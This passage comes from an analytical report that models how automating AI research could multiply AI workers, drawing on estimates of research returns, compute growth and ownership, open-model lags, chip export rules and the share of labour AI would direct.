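Progress can still be fast when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that software efficiency doubles in a month when AI first automates all the research, and they ignore duplicated work. With *r* at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency grows about 30-fold in under a year, counting the first doubling. With *r* at 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

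The size of the initial jump matters as much as *r* for the first year. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one frontier developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than today's models. Frontier companies now employ thousands. A thousandfold increase in effort would speed up progress 63-fold at λ = 0.6 but only eightfold at λ = 0.3. Eth and Davidson guess at a smaller speedup than either, with the doubling time falling from six months to one or two months. They add that the jump would at first be much smaller if the first automated researchers needed very long reasoning.

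In this version of the model, AI researchers become cheaper but not more intelligent. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research that makes them smarter. But the lower cost is what matters for the number of workers at a fixed capability level.

### With more chips every year

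Fixed compute is a simplification, since companies keep buying chips. If compute grows at a steady rate and *r* is below 1, efficiency growth eventually settles where two effects cancel. More researchers push the growth rate up by λ × (growth of *A* + growth of *C*), and harder problems pull it down by β × (growth of *A*). Setting these equal and adding the growth of compute gives

**growth rate of the AI workforce = growth rate of compute ÷ (1 − r)**

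These are logarithmic rates, so compute's yearly growth factor has to be raised to the power 1/(1 − *r*). For compute that grows 2.5-fold a year:

| *r* | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in AI workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.5-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.7 | 8.5-fold | 21-fold |
| 0.8 | 39-fold | 98-fold |
| 0.9 | 3,800-fold | 9,500-fold |

At *r* = 1 or above, growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a fixed rate. Below 1, the formula divides by 1 − *r*, so an error of 0.1 has little effect when *r* is near zero but doubles the growth rate between 0.8 and 0.9. No available method comes close to measuring *r* to within 0.1. Even if every other input is right, a forecast that takes *r* from historical data and reports a single growth rate for the AI workforce is close to worthless.

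The larger figures would also take years to reach. Suppose that *r* is 0.8 and λ is 0.6, that efficiency is growing threefold a year when AI takes over the research, and that research effort doesn't jump at that point. The AI workforce would at first grow 7.5-fold a year, and that rate would rise to about 12-fold after one year, 31-fold after three and 60-fold after five. If research effort did jump, growth would speed up sooner and could even exceed the settled rate for a while. If *r* were 0.5 instead, the growth rate would fall gradually from 7.5-fold to 6-fold a year. The loop alone would then add less research effort each year than companies have recently added by hiring people and buying chips for experiments.

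The loop also magnifies a slowdown in the supply of chips. If compute grows 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the growth of the AI workforce at *r* = 0.8 settles at 14-fold a year instead of 98-fold.

### What *r* might be

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort grew in the past. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, *r* was about 1.5. The method assumes that AI systems doing research will face the same diminishing returns as human researchers did.

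Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field to represent research effort. The best-studied field is image recognition, where the central estimate of *r* is 1.4, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, median efficiency on large problems improved 28 per cent a year while the number of American programmers grew about 7 per cent. This suggests an *r* of 4, though Eth and Davidson advise treating that number with particular caution.

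They then raise the estimate by as much as a factor of two for improvements that come after the main training, such as better tools and prompts, and by as much as another factor of two for new abilities, which efficiency measurements partly miss. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because all the historical progress happened while researchers had more chips every year. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress on existing chips, is "at least decently likely".

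These adjustments are larger than most of the differences between the measured values, so the conclusion rests more on judgement than on data. Eth and Davidson also acknowledge that the image-recognition estimate is for the compute needed to train a model, while the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run one. If running efficiency improves only as the square root of training efficiency, as under the Chinchilla rule, an *r* of 1.4 for training becomes 0.7 for running. This correction may be too large, because a developer could still use the training gains to build better AI researchers instead of more of them, but it is enough to move the central estimate below the threshold.

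Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The 22 authors, who include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

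Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a lower value of *r* in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They count both staff and chips for experiments as research effort, and estimate that each has grown about threefold a year. Efficiency has also grown about threefold a year, so *r* is 1. But they also cite an estimate of tenfold efficiency growth for the whole process of making a model, which would give an *r* of 2.1. If only staff counted and their number had doubled each year, threefold efficiency growth would give an *r* of 1.6. The evidence doesn't show whether the true value is above or below 1.

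### Experiments need chips

AI researchers have to run experiments to find out whether most ideas work, and experiments use chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of experiments stayed the same, most of the researchers would have little to do.

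Suppose researchers and experiments contribute equally to research effort, so that effort is the product of the square roots of the two quantities. If only the number of researchers grows with software efficiency, effort grows with the square root of efficiency, and growth accelerates only if *r* is above 2, rather than above 1. If researchers and experiments cannot replace each other at all, extra researchers add nothing once experiments run short.

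Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. The number of experiments would then grow with efficiency, and the threshold would go back to 1. They add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. Careful AI researchers would also catch bugs before an experiment started and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

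Whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. Chan and colleagues write that the limited data suggest it couldn't if experiments do have to grow, and that nobody knows whether they do. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

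A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, strengthens the objection. It found that advances in training algorithms had improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements only help at a larger scale, a developer with fixed chips would run out of those that help at its own scale and have to wait for more hardware. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counters that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they knew more chips were coming, and that AI researchers with fixed hardware might look elsewhere. This is possible but speculative, whereas the difference between large and small models appears in the data.

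### Work that has to wait its turn

Even unlimited chips wouldn't let a company do all its research at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try a change and see the result before they can choose the next one. The paper concludes that the standard model is wrong to assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are already.

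He adds a second limit on research effort, set by what he calls parallelization technology, which lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that manages teams of AI agents is an example. If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves more slowly than AI technology, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

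AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because a new instance can start with everything another instance knows and needs no training period. Trammell grants that this could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers a company can use, but the number would still be limited. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied group. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Until somebody does this on a large scale, any value of λ for a million AI researchers is a guess.

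Training causes another delay, since a run can last three months or more. If researchers have to train a new model before they can benefit from their discoveries, three-month runs allow at most four rounds of improvement a year. Ord shows that if each round takes a fixed time, capability cannot reach infinity by any finite date, however large the improvement in each round. He therefore considers the time per round as important as the returns to research. Growth could still be faster than exponential even with a fixed time per round.

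Eth and Davidson expect this delay to slow an explosion without preventing it. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a developer could cut its training runs to a third of their length and use the remaining factor of ten to train larger models. It could also improve an existing model after its main training, which takes less time. Both options seem realistic for a few rounds, but shorter runs use up efficiency gains that could have gone into better models.

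### The tasks AI cannot do

If AI speeds up only some research tasks, the others take up a growing share of the time. Suppose AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace. Research would go ten times as fast, no matter how many AI researchers the company had. If AI did 99 per cent, research would go 100 times as fast, so automating the last few tasks speeds up research far more than automating the first few.

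The software itself can also limit this growth. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, running a model involves two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If both use the same amount of compute at first, eliminating all the compute used by that one would at most double overall efficiency. Hardware also limits how much some programs can improve. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves half the speed that the hardware allows, it can get only twice as fast. AI research could therefore speed up temporarily, until the work AI is good at runs out.

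In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks like these don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. It is unclear whether it will. Chan and colleagues note that data are lacking on which tasks will resist automation and how much those tasks would slow the rest. AI may also become very good at tasks with a clear score, such as making code run faster, while staying weak at judging which research direction is worth a year's work. The AI workforce for scorable tasks could then grow explosively while the AI workforce for most office jobs grew at close to its old rate.

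### Chip design and chip production

AI researchers could also design better chips, and AI workers could help build and run the factories that make them. Both would raise the growth rate of compute, which the equations above take as given. At an *r* of 0.7, increasing compute growth from 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year would raise the settled growth of the AI workforce from 21-fold to about 65-fold. The additional AI workers would then speed up compute growth again.

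Judging by past progress, a feedback loop through hardware would have stronger returns than one through software. Eth and Davidson report Davidson's earlier finding that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for the type of chip used in AI. They think both figures may be too high. Forethought estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These estimates are judgements based on mathematical work that was unpublished at the time, and the differences between them are more informative than the exact values.

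The hardware loops are slower because companies have to manufacture chips and construct buildings, and a new factory takes years. A software improvement can reach every AI researcher in a company almost at once. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a few months for the software loop and a range of five to 20 years for the others.

Revenue connects the feedback loops, because better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and more research. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which the model's growth becomes infinite. This suggests that a little automation in other fields could make growth explosive even if automating software research alone would not. But the model stops being realistic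 some time before its growth becomes infinite, so the six years are better read as a sign of fast growth than as a forecast date.

Epoch AI built a more detailed simulation, *GATE* (2025), that includes some of the constraints that slow growth. In each period, the model's economy divides its investment among chips, research on hardware and software, and ordinary machines and buildings. Compute and better software determine which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available for them. Part of the output then pays for the next round of investment. Expanding quickly costs extra, and energy and physical limits can hold back computing. Users set the returns to research and the difficulty of full automation, so *GATE* can show what follows from a given *r* but offers no independent evidence about its value. It also leaves out the supply of training data and assumes that a single planner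 invests for everyone's benefit, which is not how AI companies make decisions.

### How much AI research AI does now

Most of the evidence about automated AI research comes from AI companies, and outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

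The 26 per cent is a large increase in five months, but it measures the share of the work that AI does, not how fast the research goes. If AI did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, if people have to spend time checking AI's work.

Estimates of the speed-up come from asking employees. In Anthropic's system card for its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Experienced programmers in a 2025 trial misjudged the effect of AI tools, which slowed them down.

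Still, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The answer depends on three numbers: *r*, how much research effort rises with each index point, and how much the index rises as software improves. With *r* at 1 and their estimate of the third number, each index point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold; reaching it would have taken a more than ninefold gain.

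Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. This is probably right, but it depends on *r*. With an *r* of 1.9, the top of Chan and colleagues' range, the threshold falls to 8 per cent, which Anthropic's self-reported gain would already exceed. If the true gain was only twofold, it averages about 4 per cent a point, well short of either threshold. An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise, and the latest models have probably helped researchers more per point than earlier ones did. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

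Some of the companies' other figures point to heavier use of AI in research. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This increase suggests that OpenAI considers AI researchers a worthwhile use of its chips, and that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If efficiency growth doesn't speed up to match, the estimate of *r* will have to be lowered.

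In tests of research ability, AI systems do better than people on some tasks and worse on others. They generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours. Anthropic reports that when Mythos Preview and the company's researchers each chose the next step in a project, the model's choice was better 64 per cent of the time. But according to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

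Most of these tests have answers that a computer can score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a test of work that a computer can't score. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper, and the paper's authors judged the result. In both cases tested, the agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors did not accept the research. Two papers are too few to measure a success rate, but the results fit the other evidence that AI has taken over much of the execution of AI research and much less of the judgement.

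Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier AI company into over sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. The list could show which tasks delay the others, but the ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements about companies it can't observe directly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's warning thresholds for AI research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30 per cent chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027.

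The lack of a visible acceleration so far is weak evidence that none has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as epidemiologists use a reproduction number to tell whether an outbreak will grow. In this model, AI development can pass the threshold before anyone sees progress speed up, because when *r* is slightly above 1, the early doublings take almost as long as before. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold. Better data on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers would be more informative than another year of benchmark scores, and the companies already have those figures.

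## Who owns the computing power and who can use the best models

If all actors can run the same model and use the same fraction of their compute to run it, each actor's share of the AI workforce equals its share of compute, however fast the total grows. This is because only compute then differs between actors in the formula for the AI workforce. A company with 10 per cent of the world's compute would have 10 million of the first 100 million AI workers, and 1 billion if the total rose to 10 billion.

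Shares of AI labour change only if some actors add compute faster than others, use more of it to run models, or have models that others can't use. The data on compute are fairly good, but much less is public about the models that developers keep to themselves.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the most, about 5 million H100 equivalents or a quarter of the world total, because it designs its own TPU chips as well as buying Nvidia's. Meta owned 2.3 million.

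Epoch AI gets these figures by assigning each seller's chips to buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among individual companies. The combined share of the five is therefore probably more reliable than the figure for any one of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out chips smuggled into China, so it understates what Chinese companies have. It also doesn't record where the chips are, and American companies often build data centres abroad.

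The main source on where AI computing power is located is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), in which Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled a list of large AI computing clusters. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing power on the list and China about 15 per cent. In H100 equivalents, the United States had 850,000, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000. The list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers, so a single new entry can shift the distribution. Pilz and colleagues checked the country shares against other data and consider them sound, but are unsure whether China's share really rose to 40 per cent in early 2022, as it does in their list.

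The same list shows a large shift from public to private ownership. Companies owned less than 40 per cent of the computing power in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025, while governments' and universities' share fell from about 60 to 15 per cent. The largest public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 per cent as much computing power as xAI's Colossus. Governments publish more about their systems than companies do, so the true shift may be larger. A government can still rent private chips or regulate those on its territory.

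Countries without many chips will find it hard to catch up quickly. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that the median time from project approval to operation for a large data centre is roughly 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. A German site approved at the same time as an American one would therefore open 18 months later. If the world's compute stock doubles every nine months, it would quadruple in that time, and a German site of the same size would open with a quarter of the American site's initial share of world compute.

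### The laboratories use less than half

Most of the companies that build the best models are not among those that own the most chips. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five frontier developers used in December 2025, whether or not they owned it. The last column shows each estimate as a share of 16 million H100 equivalents, roughly the number in operation if chips take three months to install.

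| Developer | H100 equivalents used | 90 per cent interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

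The five add up to 38 per cent. If chips took six months to install, only about 12 million H100 equivalents would have been running, and the five's combined share would be 51 per cent. OpenAI's figure is the most certain, because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres draw. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how their parent companies divide their chips, which neither publishes in detail. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business.

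Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists some likely users of the computing power that frontier labs don't use: smaller developers, companies that run open models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. The model that picks posts for an Instagram feed can be large, and Meta may have split its chips about evenly between recommendation systems and frontier AI in mid-2025.

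OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power is rising, because its own computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent and kept growing fourfold a year while the total tripled, their share would rise by a third each year and reach about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI doubts this is possible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

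How compute is distributed today is weak evidence about who will control the AI workforce in 2030. Two developers could come to direct most of that workforce without any mergers and without owning the chips.

### Renting, and being cut off

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, the latter also a competitor. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from xAI, another competitor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could run 7 million AI workers at GPT-5's level on 480,000 H100 equivalents. At that rate, Colossus 1 could run more than 4 million. The deal transferred the use of those chips from xAI to Anthropic without changing the ownership data.

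A renter decides what the chips do until the contract ends, when the owner can decline to renew it. A chip maker can refuse to sell to the owner, and a government can forbid the sale. Withholding chips in these ways can stop an AI workforce but can't give it new tasks.

American export rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but the companies could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as demand inside China fell. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department brought in a rule restricting such rentals. Suppliers of advanced American AI chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide a large amount of compute to a company headquartered in China or another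 country under a US arms embargo.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" across one data centre or several linked ones, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts that to about 750 H100s. At the rate just used, those chips could run roughly 11,000 AI workers. The rule also covers a middleman who rents the chips and trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

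Earlier that month, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. Operators have strong reasons to comply, even if nobody can take back the chips they already have. The world's stock of compute is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so an operator that can't buy new chips loses 60 per cent of its share within a year. It would also struggle to find another supplier, because the four largest chip designers took most of the world's packaging capacity and fast memory in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

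The curbs on rentals seem to have had some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* relays a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It also cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. If both reports are right, the same owners still have the chips, but Zhipu can run fewer AI workers than before. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips, which American suppliers can't withhold.

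### Models that anyone can download

Access is closest to equal for open models, also called *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the parameters private and sells access to the model. Closed models are usually better, so equal access also depends on how long open models take to match them.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the leading models by four months on average between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. It counted the open model as level if it won at least 5 per cent of comparisons between resampled scores, which is a generous test. Under a stricter test, where the open model's estimated score had to be higher, the lag was six months. That seems the better figure for anyone who wants AI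 workers that are just as good. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from two to eight months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release dates of models with similar scores on an index by Artificial Analysis. In November 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download 64 days after a closed model had reached its score. For Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, the delay was 175 days. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April.

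Leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best models in cyberattack skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of 6 to 7 months in October 2026 for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

Most of these figures probably understate the gap, because developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, and the models then do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version of an open model. The gap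 may also be widening. Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months, because Chinese developers have less compute to rent and American companies are making it harder to distil their models.

Open models also spread to small machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. This gives many people access to a capability but hardly affects their share of the AI workforce, because someone with one graphics card can run only a few instances of a model that a cloud company can run on a million chips.

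Anyone can run an open model, so open models bring each organisation's share of the AI workforce back towards its share of compute. An open model can also be much cheaper than a closed model of equal capability. In UK AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. If those prices reflected compute, a company could run about 45 times as many AI workers per chip on such tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with Opus 4.5. But Anthropic could also download the DeepSeek model, so every organisation's AI workforce would grow and none would gain a lasting advantage.

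### Models that developers hold back

Customers can pay to use most closed models. They direct the instances within the developer's terms, and lose access if the developer raises the price or closes the account. The developer of an open model has no such power. UK AISI notes that once the parameters are public, nobody can monitor every user, ban one or withdraw the model.

In 2026, developers also restricted access to some of their strongest systems. OpenAI limited the full cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, and Google initially did the same with Gemini 4 Argon. UK AISI had found some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in an early version of Mythos and in GPT-5.5. UK AISI and CAISI tested the open-weight model Kimi K3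 in July and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

Epoch AI notes that leading developers don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, profit or competition. Published estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones start from the closed model's release, so they leave out any time its developer spent using it internally. If a company used a model for three months before release and an open model matched it four months after release, the company's lead was seven months.

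While only one developer can use models at a given capability level, it has the world's entire AI workforce at that level, even if it has only a tenth of the world's compute.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose the AI workforce at a new capability level grows tenfold a year, and a rival reaches that level four months after the leader. The leader's workforce grows by a factor of 10^(4/12), or about 2.2, before the rival has any workers at that level. The table gives the same calculation for other delays and growth rates. The first and third rates are the ends of the range estimated earlier for combined growth. The last rate, which is probably too high, is the estimate for the first year after a model reaches a new level.

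| Lead | 8-fold a year | 10-fold | 20-fold | 71-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| 8 months | 4.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 17 |

If the rival has as much compute as the leader and an equally efficient model, it can run just as many workers on the day it arrives, so these factors don't mean that it starts out 2.2 times behind. The leader's remaining advantage is the work its AI workers have already done. If it started with 1 million workers, they would have done about 500,000 worker-years of work in the four months. The rival would start with 2.2 million and do the same amount in a little over two months. Measured in routine work, then, a four-month head start is modest and soon becomes less important.

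A lead in capability can matter more than a lead in numbers, because extra AI workers don't help with tasks that none of them can do. UK AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so 71 DeepSeek runs cost about as much as one Opus run. But DeepSeek V4 Pro completed fewer steps on average than Sonnet 4.5, which is a weaker model than Opus 4.5. Repeated runs help only if the model sometimes gets past the step that usually stops it. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than its tests of single skills, because it has only a few such simulated networks.

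The leader can also use its months of exclusive access to extend its lead, especially if its AI workers do AI research. In one example in the section on self-improvement, returns to research are 0.7, too low for progress to keep accelerating, but software efficiency still doubles three times in about four months. A leader that kept this eightfold gain to itself could run eight times as many workers per chip. With 10 per cent of the world's compute, it would have 47 per cent of the world's AI workforce if everyone else's efficiency stood still, and 38 per cent if theirs improved at the recent rate of about threefold a year. A rival could no longer catch up just by reaching the same capability level, because each of the rival's workers would need more compute.

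The leader would need chips to run experiments as well as AI researchers, and it would have to keep its methods secret. So far, leads have been hard to keep. Epoch AI measured an average delay of three months for open models between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months in early 2026. This is some evidence against a runaway leader, though it doesn't cover unreleased models. A constant delay would also be less reassuring if progress sped up, because the gap in capability would grow. At twice the present pace, a four-month delay would amount to 16 points on Epoch AI's index instead of 8.

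### Who directs the instances

Ownership data count rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so they can't show who directs the work. Data on use are more informative, but they identify only the developer, not the people using its products. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its products, which have around a billion users. Those users decide what most of the instances do at any moment, while OpenAI decides what the model will refuse, how much each user can use it, and whether to switch the chips to other work.

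Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that Epoch AI leaves out of OpenAI's total. Including them might raise that total by about 25 per cent. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips, so at least three parties have some say over each instance: the customer who sets the task, the developer who trained the model and the company that runs the hardware.

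The data also don't show what the chips are used for. A million H100 equivalents could be ranking advertisements, training a model, or running millions of AI workers. The owner can switch between these uses much faster than anyone could build a new data centre, so a company whose chips now mostly recommend videos may be able to run a large AI workforce at short notice. Google and Meta, the clearest cases, own about a third of the world's AI compute, and their frontier laboratories used less than half of it at the end of 2025.

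## Economic models of labour when AI workers multiply

A company that ran a tenth of the world's AI workers in 2025 directed very little of the world's work, because people still did nearly all of it. As AI workers multiply, such a company directs more of the total even if its share of the chips never changes:

**actor's share of all labour = (its share of the AI workforce × AI workforce) ÷ (human workforce + AI workforce)**

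The formula leaves out any people the actor employs. UN News (2026) reports a forecast that 186 million people, or 4.9 per cent of the world's labour force, will be out of work in 2026. That implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom about 3.6 billion have jobs. In the table, the AI workforce starts at the 7 million workers that OpenAI's chips could run in 2025, the number of human workers stays constant, and the actor has 10 per cent of the AI workforce.

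| Yearly growth of the AI workforce | Years until it equals the human workforce | Actor's share of all labour at that point | Actor's share one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | 5.1 | 5% | 7.7% |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 5% | 9.1% |
| 30-fold | 1.8 | 5% | 9.7% |

At the start, the actor directs 0.02 per cent of all labour. Its share eventually approaches 10 per cent.

More and better chips alone would give growth of roughly 3.4-fold a year. Including more efficient software gives a range of 8- to 20-fold, which contains the tenfold rate. Thirtyfold growth would probably require AI systems to do much of the research that improves AI. At tenfold growth, the wide uncertainty in the starting figure only moves the crossing point between 1.1 and 4.0 years. That figure is also for one company. Starting from the 220 million AI workers that all the world's chips could have run, tenfold annual growth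 would reach the crossing point in 1.2 years.

This calculation's assumptions are a bigger problem than its inputs. It assumes that an AI worker can fully replace a person in any job, which no current model can do. It also assumes that growth continues at the same rate for years. At 3.4-fold, growth would have to continue well past 2027, when Dean expects the supply of new chips to slow.

### Tasks that only people can do

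If AI can do only some tasks, labour for the others becomes scarce and well paid. In a hypothetical economy, 100 people make a product, and each unit takes one worker on task A and one on task B. With 50 people on each task, they make 50 units. Then 900 AI workers arrive that can do only task A. All 100 people move to task B, and output doubles to 100 units. The workforce has grown tenfold, but 800 of the AI workers are idle. Task A now costs almost nothing, so nearly all the income goes to people.

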